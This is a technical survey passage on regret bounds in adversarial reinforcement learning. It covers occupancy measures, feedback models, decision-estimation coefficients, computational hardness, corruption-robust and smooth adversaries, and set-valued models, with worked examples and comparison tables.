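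Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization*, had already reached the right dependence on S under full feedback on the rewards. Their method runs a separate online learner for every state and step instead of using occupancy measures, and it takes no more computation than ordinary dynamic programming. Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) then obtained the same dependence on S under bandit feedback. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes after which average regret falls below a tenth of the maximum reward for 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, ignoring constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with T.

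| Source | Transitions | Feedback on rewards | Regret | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimin and Neu | known | bandit | H√(SAT) | 2,000 |
| Chi Jin and colleagues | unknown | bandit | H²S√(AT) | 2 million |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | unknown | full | √(H⁷SAT) | 200 million |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | unknown | bandit | H³√(SAT) | 20 million |
| Li and Tsuchiya; Zhang | unknown | bandit | √(H³SAT) | 20,000 |

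Tiapkin and colleagues' bound improves on earlier ones only when S is at least H³, so it does badly here. The 20,000 episodes in the last row are also far from what the proofs guarantee. For an MDP of this size, Li and Tsuchiya's algorithm has to observe a transition more than 100 billion times before it estimates that transition's probability, and until then it discards the rest of any trajectory that includes it. Their result therefore settles how regret grows but doesn't provide a practical method.

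The convexified DEC is too pessimistic for this setting, so Liu, Wei and Zimmert adapt the DEC. Their learner groups pairs of models and policies and learns which group is right. This lets it choose a level of detail between that of E2D, which estimates the full model, and that of ExO⁺, which estimates only the best decision.

### Why occupancy measures fail when transitions change

Suppose the adversary alternates between two models. In the first, the learner moves from the start to state y and then wins. In the second, it moves to state z and then wins. State z would lead to a loss in the first model, and y would lead to a loss in the second, but the learner never reaches the losing state in either model, so it wins every episode. In an MDP that averages the two models' transitions, it would reach y or z with equal probability and then win only half the time.

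The average of a policy's occupancy measures over several models generally differs from its occupancy measure under the average model, and may not belong to any MDP. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, identify this mismatch as the reason estimating average transitions fails. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, add that the set of possible occupancy measures also changes between episodes, so the learner has no fixed set to search.

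The learner can still treat whole policies as decisions, as in Hedge and Exp3, because those methods only need an estimate of each policy's reward. The quality of these estimates depends on what the learner observes.

### Four kinds of feedback

Schlisselberg and colleagues let the adversary change both rewards and transitions in every episode, and they vary the feedback on each separately. After each episode, a learner with full feedback on the rewards sees the whole reward function, and one with full feedback on the transitions sees all transition probabilities. The benchmark is the best fixed Markov policy. The last two columns give the number of episodes after which the upper bound guarantees average regret below a tenth of the maximum reward, for 10 states and 2 actions, using the constants in the proofs.

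| Rewards | Transitions | Upper bound | Lower bound | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | full | √(H³ST log A) | √(H³ST log A) | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| bandit | full | √(H³S²AT log A) | √(H³SAT) | 280,000 | 830,000 |
| full | bandit | √(A^H · ST) | √(A^(H−1) · ST) | 14 million | 4.5 × 10^13 |
| bandit | bandit | √(A^H · ST) | √(A^H · ST) | 14 million | 4.5 × 10^13 |

The exponential bounds omit powers of H and logarithms. The third row's upper bound follows from the fourth row's, because a learner can ignore the extra feedback.

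With full feedback on both rewards and transitions, the learner can compute the reward every policy would have received and run Hedge over all the policies. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) uses this approach, and Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that its regret is the best possible. Their adversary divides the T episodes into about HS blocks, one for each combination of a state and a step in the first half of the episode. Within a block, only the action in that state at that step matters, and it determines the rewards for the whole second half of the episode. Each block is then a separate problem with A options, a reward of order H and T/(HS) episodes, so the learner's regret in each block is about H√(T log A/(HS)). Because no two blocks use the same state and step,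 a single Markov policy can be optimal in all of them, and the regrets add up to about √(H³ST log A).

If the learner sees the transitions but only its own rewards, it can compute how likely each policy was to visit each state-action pair. It divides an observed reward by its own probability of visiting that pair to get an estimate for every policy that might have gone there. The learner has to estimate HSA rewards per episode, and this number grows only linearly with the episode length H.

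A learner that doesn't know the transitions can't tell from one trajectory where other actions would have led. But if the transitions are deterministic, two policies that take the same H actions in an episode also have the same trajectory, so the learner can credit the observed reward to every policy that would have acted the same way. Each episode therefore splits the policies into at most A^H groups, according to the actions they take. The same holds for random transitions if we imagine that the adversary draws the outcome for every state, action and step before the episode starts.

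Because of this grouping, the bound contains A^H instead of the number of policies, A^(SH). For 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the grouping reduces the number of episodes required from about 10^34, for Exp3 with each policy as a separate arm, to 14 million. The requirement still grows exponentially with H, as the figures for 30 steps show.

The lower bound in the last row uses the random labels of Tian and colleagues, extended from 2 actions to A. The adversary divides the states into S/2 pairs, hides a separate string of actions in each pair, and gives each pair an equal share of the episodes. Revealing the rewards can expose only the last action of each string, which lowers the exponent from H to H − 1. Revealing the transitions would expose nearly all of the string. In the secret-code construction, the transitions of MDP 1 reveal all of the code except its last action, and the adversary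 draws MDP 1 once every L episodes on average.

### The DEC under full feedback

The convexified DEC accounts for the difference between these cases. Under full feedback on rewards and transitions, the learner observes the episode's whole model, so a mixture is a probability distribution over models from which the learner sees one draw per round. Let M̄ be the reference mixture and M the opponent's, with total reward scaled between 0 and 1, and let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between the two mixtures. D² doesn't depend on the decision because the observation doesn't.

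The earlier argument for bandits with full feedback therefore carries over to mixtures. The expected rewards of any decision under M and M̄ still differ by at most D, so the best decision for M̄ has regret at most 2D under M. Subtracting γD² leaves at most 2D − γD², which is never more than 1/γ, so dec_γ(co(ℳ)) ≤ 1/γ for any class ℳ. Under full feedback, the adversary's mixture can't match the reference model at the decisions the learner is likely to make while differing from it elsewhere.

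Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues' general upper bound is 8√(CT ln(|Π|/δ)) when the convexified DEC is C/γ, and it now applies with C = 1. There are A^(SH) deterministic Markov policies, so ln|Π| is SH ln A. Multiplying by H for the larger rewards gives H√(T · SH log A), or √(H³ST log A), as in the first row of the table.

The other upper bounds in the table also have the form H√(C · T · ln|Π|), up to constants. The factor C is SA when the learner sees the transitions but only its own rewards, and A^H when it doesn't see the transitions. The number of policies is the same in all four cases, so it can't be what makes regret exponential in H. When each episode is informative about all the policies, Hedge can handle 2^100 of them because only the logarithm of their number enters the bound.

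### Few episodes but too much computation

An algorithm with polynomial regret can still be inefficient. Hedge, for example, has to keep a weight for every policy. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that under full feedback, an efficient algorithm for adversarial MDPs would solve *learning parity with noise*, a notoriously difficult problem.

In that problem, someone has chosen a secret subset of the n positions. The learner receives random strings of n bits, each labeled "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones in the secret positions. A fixed fraction of the labels are wrong. If the secret positions are 1 and 3, for example, the correct label is "odd" for 100 and "even" for 101. With unlimited computing time, a few examples per position are enough to determine the subset, but nobody knows a fast way to find it. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes that rely on this difficulty.

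An adversarial MDP can encode the problem as follows, along the lines of a construction in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020):

1. The state records whether the count so far is odd or even, starting with even.
2. At step i, the learner either includes position i or skips it. If it includes the position and the i-th bit of this episode's string is 1, the state switches. Otherwise it stays the same.
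3. After n steps, the state is the learner's guess, and the reward is 1 if the guess matches the label.

Each new string changes the transitions, and each new label changes the final reward. The policy that includes exactly the secret positions earns 1 whenever the label is correct. A learner with low regret would therefore predict labels almost as well as someone who knows the secret. With 100 bits, a policy makes at most 200 two-way choices, so Hedge brings average regret below 0.1 after about 7,000 episodes, but it must update up to 2^200 weights after each episode.

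*Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives the best known running time as 2 to a power of order n/log n for the version of the problem in the original proof, where the labels may be wrong in any pattern. An earlier version of the 2013 paper by Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári had left open whether an efficient algorithm exists. A 2004 hardness proof by Even-Dar and colleagues seemed to assume that the learner fixes an action for every state in advance, whereas an online algorithm only needs to choose an action for its current state.

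Later results rest on a more standard assumption than the hardness of parity. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that the problem is NP-hard even with deterministic transitions and episodes of three steps. Unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently, which few researchers believe, no algorithm can run in polynomial time per round and also keep regret below a polynomial in S times T^(1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. With three steps, A^H is only A³, so a polynomial number of episodes is enough even under bandit feedback. Short episodes can therefore require too much computation even though they avoid the exponential number of episodes needed when episodes are long and transitions are hidden.

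Liu, Wang and Jin prove a similar result for Markov games under conditions that favour the learner even more. The learner knows the rules of the game, and the opponent draws its policy at random from a known set of about H Markov policies and reveals it after every episode. Even so, an efficient learning algorithm would give an efficient algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem.

### Policies with memory

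All the bounds so far compare the learner with the best Markov policy, although a policy with memory can do much better when the transitions change. Wang and colleagues give an example of five episodes, three with one model and two with another. Both models lead to the same state before the last action, but through different earlier states, and they require different last actions. A Markov policy has to pick one action for that state, so it fails in at least two of the five episodes, while a policy that remembers the earlier state succeeds in all five.

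Minimax regret against the best policy with memory is of order √((SA)^H · T), up to logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues prove the upper and lower bounds, and their algorithm estimates the rewards of whole trajectories instead of estimating transitions. For 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, (SA)^H is about 10^13, while the corresponding quantity for Markov policies, A^H · S, is 10,240.

The additional factor comes from ln|Π| in the formula H√(C · T · ln|Π|). A Markov policy specifies an action for each of the SH state-step pairs. A deterministic policy with memory specifies one for each of the roughly S^H possible state sequences. (The sequences can leave out past actions, since the policy determines those from the states.) So ln|Π| rises from SH ln A to about S^H ln A. The factor C is still A^H, because policies that take the same actions in an episode still have the same trajectory.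 The product C · ln|Π| is therefore about (SA)^H ln A.

The two exponential factors therefore have different causes. A^H comes from not seeing the transitions, and S^H comes from comparing the learner with policies that have memory. Full feedback removes only A^H. Hedge over all policies with memory would then have regret of order √(S^H · T log A), up to powers of H.

Liu, Wang and Jin show that some exponential dependence is unavoidable here, using a game with a single state and two actions for each player. The learner's only reward is 1 for matching the opponent's last action with its own last action. In every episode, the opponent chooses each of its H actions by a fair coin toss, and it reveals its policy afterwards. Every learner wins half the time on average, but the best policy in hindsight can identify the episode from the opponent's first H − 1 actions and choose the right last action.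 With 21 steps, there are about a million possible sequences of these first actions, so few repeat over 100,000 episodes, and this policy wins about 98% of the time. In general, regret is of order min(T, 2^H).

The same trick works in an MDP with fixed transitions if the benchmark includes policies that choose actions based on the rewards received. Tiny random rewards in the early steps, which don't depend on the learner's actions, can serve as the fingerprint. Polynomial regret with adversarial rewards therefore depends on restricting the benchmark to policies that use only states and actions.

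### Opponents who reveal their policies

If the opponent in a Markov game reveals its policy after each episode, the learner can combine that policy with an estimate of the game's fixed rules to work out what each of its own policies would have earned. This comes close to full feedback on the transitions.

Liu, Wang and Jin turn this into an algorithm that gives every policy in the benchmark a weight, as Hedge does. It estimates the policies' rewards optimistically, adding a bonus for situations it has rarely seen. Against the best Markov policy, its regret is of order √(H⁴S²AT), up to logarithmic factors, where A is now the number of action pairs, with one action for each player. The opponent may use any policies, including those with memory. If the learner saw only the opponent's actions, regret could be exponential in H, as in the lower bounds above.

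Competing with policies that have memory is possible if the opponent uses few different policies. The best policy in hindsight is always a best response to some mixture of the policies the opponent has played. The learner can therefore ignore all policies except the best responses to a fine grid of such mixtures. If the opponent uses m different policies, the logarithm of the number of candidates is of order m, up to logarithmic factors, instead of exponential in H. Regret is then of order

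√(H⁴S²AT) + √(mSAH³T) + m·H√T.

The learner doesn't need to know the opponent's policies in advance. Regret still grows more slowly than T even if m increases over time, as long as it grows more slowly than √T. In the fingerprint game, m is as large as 2^H, so this bound doesn't help.

### Equilibrium value and policy regret

A weaker benchmark can make learning feasible even if the opponent reveals nothing. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the *equilibrium value* is the reward the learner can guarantee against any opponent. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) note in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* that an algorithm by Tian and colleagues limits the total shortfall from this value to order √T, whatever the opponent does.

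A learner that matches the equilibrium value may still fail to exploit a weak opponent. Liu, Wang and Jin give the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock in the first half of T rounds and paper in the second. The equilibrium strategy picks each option with probability 1/3 and breaks even on average, so it does not fall short of the equilibrium value. Playing paper throughout would have won every round of the first half and tied the rest, so the equilibrium strategy's regret against the best fixed action is at least T/2.

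*Policy regret* changes the benchmark in another way. It compares the learner's reward with what a fixed policy would have earned if the learner had used it from the start, accounting for how the opponent would have reacted to that policy, which ordinary regret leaves out.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that this can be much harder. An opponent with unlimited memory can base all its later play on the learner's first policy, so one bad choice at the start can cause policy regret of order T. Even if the opponent reacts only to the learner's current policy, and always in the same way, policy regret can be of order min(T, A^(SH)). The exponent is SH rather than H because two policies that take the same actions in an episode may still provoke different responses, so the learner can't group them.

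Learning becomes feasible if the opponent is also *consistent*, meaning that it responds similarly to similar policies. If such an opponent reacts only to the current policy, policy regret is of order √(H⁵SA²BT), where A is the number of learner actions and B is the number of opponent actions, up to logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with T.

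## Adversaries with limited power

The exponential lower bounds for MDPs rely on an adversary who can change any transition in any episode. Few changing environments are that hostile. Researchers have therefore studied adversaries who can make only limited total change, interfere only at certain steps, or choose only from a restricted set of models. Another approach gives the adversary more freedom but compares the learner's reward only with what the learner could have guaranteed itself.

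### Corruption budgets

In a *corruption model*, an adversary distorts a fixed base MDP, and the regret bound depends on the total distortion C. For transitions, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, use a definition of the form

C = Σₜ Σ_h max over (s, a) of Σ_{s′} |P_{t,h}(s′ | s, a) − P_h(s′ | s, a)|,

where P is the base MDP and Pₜ is the one in force in episode t. If the adversary lowers the probability of one next state from 0.8 to 0.7 and raises another's from 0.2 to 0.3, it uses up 0.2 of its budget at that step. The most it can use is 2 per step, or 2HT in total.

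*Corruption-Robust Exploration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, by Lykouris and colleagues, gave the first sublinear regret bound that tolerates any departure from fixed transitions under bandit feedback. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), reduced the bound to order √T + C, ignoring the dependence on the size of the MDP. The table compares this with earlier bounds over a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Because the total reward per episode is at most 1, any bound above a million is useless.

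| Regret bound | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | over 1 million |
| √T + C² | 11,000 | over 1 million |
| (1 + C)^(1/4) · T^(3/4) | 100,000 | 178,000 |
| √T + C^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | 47,000 | 101,000 |
| √((1 + C)T) | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 |

No algorithm can avoid the term C if regret is measured in the base environment. In the two-arm bandit from earlier, arm 1 gives reward 1/2, and arm 2 has mean 3/4 under model A and 1/4 under model B. Under either model, the adversary can change arm 2's mean to 1/2. This uses 1/4 unit of the budget per round, so the adversary can continue for 4C rounds, during which the learner gets no information about which model is the base. If the learner pulls arm 2 in n of those rounds, its regret is n/4 under B and (4C − n)/4 under A. These add up to C, so the regret is at least C/2 under one of the models.

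Wei and colleagues' learner doesn't need to know C. An algorithm that knows C can widen its confidence intervals to allow for that much tampering, but if it has to guess, a value that is too low makes the intervals too narrow, and one that is too high makes it explore too much. The learner runs several copies of such an algorithm with different guesses and draws one at random to play each episode. It can detect when a copy does worse than its guess allows by comparing the copies' rewards.

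The problem is harder in linear MDPs, where the algorithm with √T + C regret is computationally inefficient. The efficient alternative replaces C in the bound with √(T · Σₜ cₜ²), where cₜ is the corruption in episode t. This term equals C if the adversary spreads its changes evenly over all T episodes. If the adversary instead spends a budget of 1,000 on only 1,000 of a million episodes, one unit in each, C is 1,000 and the new term is about 32,000.

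### Two benchmarks for corrupted environments

Wei and colleagues measure regret in the base MDP, while Jin and colleagues measure it in the MDPs that the adversary played. Jin and colleagues also obtain √T + C, where C includes only changes in transitions, so the rewards may be fully adversarial. When regret is measured in the base MDP, C must also include changes in rewards, because false rewards can hide that MDP's best policy. If only the transitions change and total reward is at most 1, the two regrets differ by at most C, so each bound implies the other up to constants.

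The choice matters more if only the rewards change and the base MDP is easy. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* bounds Reg, the regret on the rewards actually played, by order U + √(UC) plus a term of order log² T, where U = H⁴S²A(log² T)/Δ and Δ is the smallest margin. The square root comes from the self-bounding argument, which gives a bound of the form Reg ≤ √(UR), where R is the regret in the base MDP. Since R exceeds Reg by at most about C, Reg² ≤ U(Reg + C), which implies Reg ≤ U + √(UC). If U = 1,000 and C = 100,000, the bound is 11,000, while regret in the base MDP could still be around 100,000.

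A budget is a poor measure when the same small part of the environment is adversarial in every episode. Suppose that one transition leads to state y in half the episodes and to state z in the others, and nothing else changes. Even if the base MDP gives y and z equal probability, each episode adds 1 to C, so C is at least T and the bound √T + C is vacuous. Because the definition of C takes the maximum over states, this happens even if the learner rarely visits the state where the transition changes.

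Whether regret must be linear in such a case depends on the benchmark. Linear regret can be unavoidable when it is measured in the base MDP, as the two-arm example shows with C = T/4. When regret is measured on the MDPs actually played, it need not be linear, and the bound is simply loose.

### A few adversarial steps

Schlisselberg and colleagues avoid this weakness by counting adversarial steps. In their main model, the adversary controls all rewards and the transitions at Λ fixed steps of the episode, while the other transitions are unknown but never change. Their examples are a network with one vulnerable router and a robot that faces a few obstacles. Only the rewards are adversarial when Λ = 0, and all the transitions are too when Λ = H − 1.

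Since a policy's occupancy measure now changes between episodes, Schlisselberg and colleagues split it into a factor that stays fixed and one that changes. Let a *condition* c list the state, action and next state at every adversarial step before step h. Then define

- μ_h(s, a, c) as the probability that the policy follows c, reaches s at step h and takes a, assuming that the adversarial transitions lead where c says;
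- ϱₜ(c) as the probability that they do lead there in episode t, which is a product of Λ or fewer transition probabilities.

The ordinary occupancy measure in episode t is

q_{t,h}(s, a) = Σ_c μ_h(s, a, c) · ϱₜ(c).

The factor μ, called the *conditioned occupancy measure*, depends only on the policy and the fixed transitions, while ϱₜ depends only on the adversary. A policy's expected reward in episode t is the sum of μ_h(s, a, c) times ϱₜ(c)rₜ(s, a). The learner can therefore treat ϱₜ(c)rₜ(s, a) as an adversarial reward and search a fixed set of μ's, just as it would search occupancy measures if the transitions never changed.

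In the example with y and z, a policy that plays left in y and right in z has μ equal to 1 at (y, left) for the condition "went to y" and at (z, right) for "went to z". In each episode, ϱ is 1 for one of the conditions and 0 for the other. The learner never observes all of ϱₜ, but it can still estimate ϱₜ(c)rₜ(s, a). When it reaches a triple (s, a, c), it divides the reward by its highest plausible estimate of μ plus a small constant. The triple occurs with probability μ · ϱₜ, so the result is close to ϱₜ(c)rₜ(s, a) on average.

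The drawback is a larger search space. Occupancy measures sum to 1 at each step, but the μ's sum to 2 in the example and can sum to S^Λ in general.

The table shows the resulting bounds for rewards of up to 1 per step. The last column gives the number of episodes after which average regret falls below a tenth of the maximum reward, for S = 10, H = 20, A = 4 and Λ = 2, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the first three rows, this number also accounts for two further terms, H²S√(AT) and H³S²A, from estimating the fixed transitions.

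| Adversarial steps | Benchmark | Main term | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Λ known steps, anywhere | policies with memory | H√(S^(2Λ+1) · A^(Λ+1) · T) | 860 million |
| Λ known steps in a row | policies with memory | H√(S^(Λ+2) · A^(Λ+1) · T) | 150 million |
| Λ known steps in a row | Markov policies | H√(S³ · A^(Λ+1) · T) | 46 million |
| all steps | Markov policies | √(H³ · S · A^H · T) | 2 × 10^16 |

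In the second row, the paper's abstract has S^(Λ+1), but the theorem and its proof give S^(Λ+2). The exponential factor A^(Λ+1) is 64 in this example, while A^H is about a trillion. In the third row, estimating the fixed transitions takes more episodes than dealing with the adversary.

The smaller bound for Markov policies comes from treating the adversarial block as a single decision. When the learner enters the block, it picks a complete plan, with an action for every state and step. The example has up to 4^20 such plans, but the learner can group them by the two actions they take in an episode, which leaves 16 groups. The earlier bound for fully adversarial transitions uses the same grouping. The algorithm still has to keep track of every plan, so it isn't computationally efficient. The algorithm for policies with memory runs in time polynomial in S^Λ, A^Λ, H and T.

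Some exponential dependence on Λ is unavoidable, because the adversary can use the random labels of Tian and colleagues to hide a string of Λ actions in its own steps.

If the learner doesn't know which steps are adversarial, it can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each possible choice, 190 in the example, and use Exp3 to select among them. An episode is useful only to the copy that played it, so the learner has to give every copy a minimum share ξ of the episodes. This forced exploration adds regret proportional to ξT, and the scarcity of data adds a term proportional to √(T/ξ). The best choice of ξ is of order T^(−1/3), which makes both terms of order T^(2/3). The main term of the bound is then

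H^(1+Λ/3) · S^((2Λ+1)/3) · A^((Λ+1)/3) · T^(2/3),

and the number of episodes in the example rises from 860 million to about 2.6 trillion. Schlisselberg and colleagues think that T^(2/3) is probably not optimal, because it comes from this general-purpose reduction and not from the problem itself.

### Constraints on the set of models

*Decision Making in Changing Environments* (Chen and Rakhlin, 2025) limits the adversary in a more general way, by restricting the models it may use. In its *hybrid* framework, the learner knows a list of sets of models, 𝒦₁, …, 𝒦ₙ. The adversary secretly commits to one set before the first round, and in every round it may pick any model from that set based on the learner's past behaviour. This is the stochastic setting if each set contains a single model, and the adversarial setting if the only set in the list is the full class ℳ.

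The adversary can mix models within its set, but not across sets. The relevant class is therefore

ℳ_𝒦 = co(𝒦₁) ∪ … ∪ co(𝒦ₙ),

and the hybrid version of the DEC is the constrained DEC from earlier, computed on ℳ_𝒦. Under conditions on the reward function and on how fast the coefficient shrinks, Chen and Rakhlin prove that minimax regret lies between

T · dec^c_ε(ℳ_𝒦) with ε of order √(1/T), and T · dec^c_ε(ℳ_𝒦) with ε of order √((ln n + ln|Π|)/T),

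up to logarithms. The upper bound uses a generalisation of ExO⁺ and, as in the fully adversarial case, holds against adaptive adversaries.

Constraining the adversary can make the two-arm bandit much easier. Suppose arm 2's mean can change every round but must stay within one range throughout, either 0.65 to 0.85 or 0.15 to 0.35. The adversary can no longer create a near-tie with arm 1 by mixing the two models in nearly equal shares. A few hundred pulls of arm 2 are enough to distinguish the two cases, and the same arm is best in every remaining round.

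But restricting the adversary to very few models may not help the learner. In the secret-code construction, the L MDPs that belong to one code can form one set 𝒦ᵢ, so the adversary chooses from only L MDPs, and ln n is only L ln A. Regret is still exponential in L because co(𝒦ᵢ) contains the latent MDP that hides the code.

### Smooth adversaries and contaminated data

Chen and Rakhlin apply their framework to *smooth* adversaries, who cannot make any outcome much more likely than it is under a base model. For a number σ between 0 and 1, every model that the adversary plays has to satisfy

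probability of any outcome ≤ (1/σ) · its probability under the base model,

for every decision. With σ = 1/2, an event with probability 1% under the base model can have at most probability 2%, and an impossible event stays impossible. The learner knows a class of possible base models but not which one applies. Averages of smooth models are smooth, so each constraint set is already convex, and the regret bounds hold with the DEC of the union of these sets. The estimation term depends on the logarithm of the number of base models, not of all the models the adversary could play.

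Smoothness does not always make MDPs easy. In the secret-code construction, a run of the reference MDP ends in death at one of the first L − 1 steps or in survival to the end, and each of these L outcomes has probability 1/L. For any fixed sequence of actions, each MDP in the mixture makes one outcome certain, which multiplies that outcome's probability by L. The bonus on the final reward contributes another factor of at most 2. An adversary with σ = 1/(2L) can therefore use the whole construction, even if the learner knows the base model. For a code of 20 actions, σ = 0.025.

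A second application concerns *contaminated* data. With probability 1 − β, the learner sees a genuine observation from a fixed true model, and otherwise the adversary invents one. In the main version of this problem, the learner only has to name a good decision for the true model at the end, and regret along the way isn't counted. The corresponding DEC replaces the distance between a model and the reference with the smallest distance that the adversary can achieve through contamination. If β is 0.1, for example, a coin with a true heads probability of 0.5 can appear to have any probability from 0.45 to 0.55, and a coin with a true probability of 0.6 can appear to have any from 0.54 to 0.64. The adversary can make both look like 0.545, so no amount of data will distinguish them.

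The framework also covers learners with restricted observations. Chen and Rakhlin use it to prove near-optimal regret of order √T for linear contextual bandits under local differential privacy, where the learner sees only deliberately randomised data. The best rate for that problem had been an open question.

### Fixed transitions in general model classes

The previous section's results on adversarial rewards with fixed transitions were about tabular MDPs. Liu, Wei and Zimmert developed a framework for general classes independently of Chen and Rakhlin. They divide pairs of a model and a policy into groups. The environment commits to one group at the start and may then pick any model from it. For fixed transitions and adversarial rewards, each pair (P, π*) of a transition function and a comparison policy has its own group, which contains every model with transitions P, whatever its rewards.

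Their algorithm keeps a distribution ρ over groups. In each round it solves a game in which an opponent chooses a distribution over models and policies, and the learner pays

expected regret − (1/η) · KL(posterior over groups, ρ),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions. After observing the outcome, the learner updates the opponent's distribution by Bayes' rule, and the result becomes the next ρ. Xu and Zeevi's algorithmic beliefs work in the same way, but concern only the best policy or only the model.

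The regret is at most (ln of the number of groups)/η, plus T times the worst value of the game. That value is in turn at most the DEC, in a version with KL divergence, of the class obtained by mixing models only within groups. This is again a union of convex hulls. For finite classes, with ℛ the set of reward functions and 𝒫 the set of transition functions, three choices of group compare as follows:

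| What the learner estimates | What may change | Estimation term | DEC computed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole model | nothing | ln(∣ℛ∣·∣𝒫∣) | ℳ |
| transitions and the best policy | rewards | ln(∣Π∣·∣𝒫∣) | mixtures with the same transitions |
| only the best policy | everything | ln∣Π∣ | co(ℳ) |

With 2^100 policies and a thousand possible transition functions, the estimation term is about 76 in the second row and 69 in the third. In exchange for the slightly larger term, the learner avoids the exponential DEC of the full hull. Liu, Wei and Zimmert conclude that the decision-making complexity is essentially the same with adversarial rewards as in a fixed environment, if the set of reward functions is convex.

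The learner may use coarser groups than the environment requires, which lowers the estimation term but gives the opponent in the game more freedom. In fixed environments, grouping models by their optimal values gave the first √T regret bound for linear Q*/V* MDPs, where the best earlier rate was T^(2/3). In these MDPs, the optimal values of states and of state-action pairs are both linear in known features.

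When there are many states, ln|𝒫| can be very large because there are so many possible transition functions. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* therefore groups transition functions that give the comparison policy the same values under every reward function. In a linear MDP with d features and H steps, two transition functions are in the same group if the policy's average features are the same under both at each step. So dH numbers identify a group, regardless of the number of states. With 5 features and 20 steps, that is 100 numbers.

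The paper's new coefficient, *Dig-DEC*, subtracts two kinds of information from the regret: how much an observation changes the learner's beliefs about the groups, as before, and how much the groups' predictions differ from the true model. Earlier work on learning values without estimating the model used *optimism*, which favours policies that might turn out to be very good. With adversarial rewards, optimism requires an explicit estimate of each round's reward function, which is hard to construct from bandit feedback. Dig-DEC does not need this estimate, and it is never larger than its optimistic counterpart.

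With fixed transitions, adversarial rewards and bandit feedback, this gives the first sublinear regret bounds that don't depend on the number of models. They rest on three assumptions:

- Rewards are linear in features that the learner knows.
- Within a group, the reward function determines the comparison policy's values.
- The transitions have a suitable structure. For example, one distribution over state-action pairs may roughly cover the visits of every policy, while the set of candidate value functions is closed under a step of dynamic programming.

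Low-rank MDPs with unknown reward features don't fit this scheme well. The estimation term would grow polynomially with the number of possible feature maps, while an earlier specialised algorithm depends on that number only logarithmically.

In fixed environments, the same paper reduces regret from T^(3/4) to T^(2/3) in one general case and from T^(5/6) to T^(7/9) in another. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret falls from about 32,000 to 10,000 in the first case and from 100,000 to about 46,000 in the second. If the value functions are closed under dynamic programming, regret falls to √T.

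### Models that leave part of the environment open

All these approaches assume that some model in the class describes each round exactly. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, object that any exact description of the physical world would be far too large to learn. In their framework, a model M assigns to each decision π a convex set M(π) of distributions over observations. In each round, nature may choose any distribution from that set, and its choice may depend on the past. For example, a robot's model could give precise probabilities for the motion of its own arm, but only a range of possibilities for the people around it.

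The benchmark is the reward that the learner could guarantee. Write f(M, π) for the lowest expected reward that M allows for π. Regret is then

T · max over π of f(M, π) − the learner's expected total reward,

for the worst behaviour of nature that M allows. Suppose that arm 1 pays 1/2, and the model says only that arm 2's mean lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The guaranteed values are 0.5 and 0.3, so a learner who always pulls arm 1 has no regret, even if arm 2 actually pays 0.9 in every round. More than one model can be true, however. If the class also contains the model "arm 2 pays at least 0.8" and nature always respects it, low regret on that model requires the learner to earn about 0.8 per round.

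This benchmark avoids the exponential lower bounds. In the secret-code construction, every policy has mean reward 1/2 in MDP 2, and nature may play MDP 2 in every episode, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. The learner earns at least 1/2 whatever it does, so its regret is at most zero.

The DEC needs a new measure of distance, because a set may be consistent with an estimate without being equal to it. For two sets of distributions, Appel and Kosoy define

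D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ, min over ν in Φ, of D(μ, ν).

This is zero whenever Ψ is contained in Φ, so it isn't symmetric. The distance from a fair coin to the set of all coins with heads probability between 0.4 and 0.6 is zero, but the distance in the other direction is positive. The analogue of the original DEC is

dec_γ(ℋ, M̄) = min over p, max over M in ℋ, of the average of [ max f(M, ·) − f(M̄, π) − γ · D²(M̄(π) → M(π)) ],

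where ℋ is the class of set-valued models and π is drawn from p. The learner's reward now comes from the estimate M̄, because M doesn't determine what nature will actually do.

A version of E2D still works, but low estimation error is no longer enough. If arm 2's mean may lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9, an estimate of 0.9 is at distance zero from the model, yet nature may always deliver 0.3. Let β be the total estimation error and α the total amount by which predicted rewards exceed actual ones. The same step of subtracting and adding γ times the error as in the ordinary analysis then gives

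regret ≤ T · max dec_γ + γβ + α.

An estimator that averages past outcomes can make α linear in T, so Appel and Kosoy use one modeled on a prediction market. They also define a *fuzzy* DEC, the smallest value of max(dec_γ, 0) + γε² over all γ > 0. It replaces the hard limit of the constrained DEC with a gradual one, because the algorithm for the hard limit didn't carry over to set-valued models.

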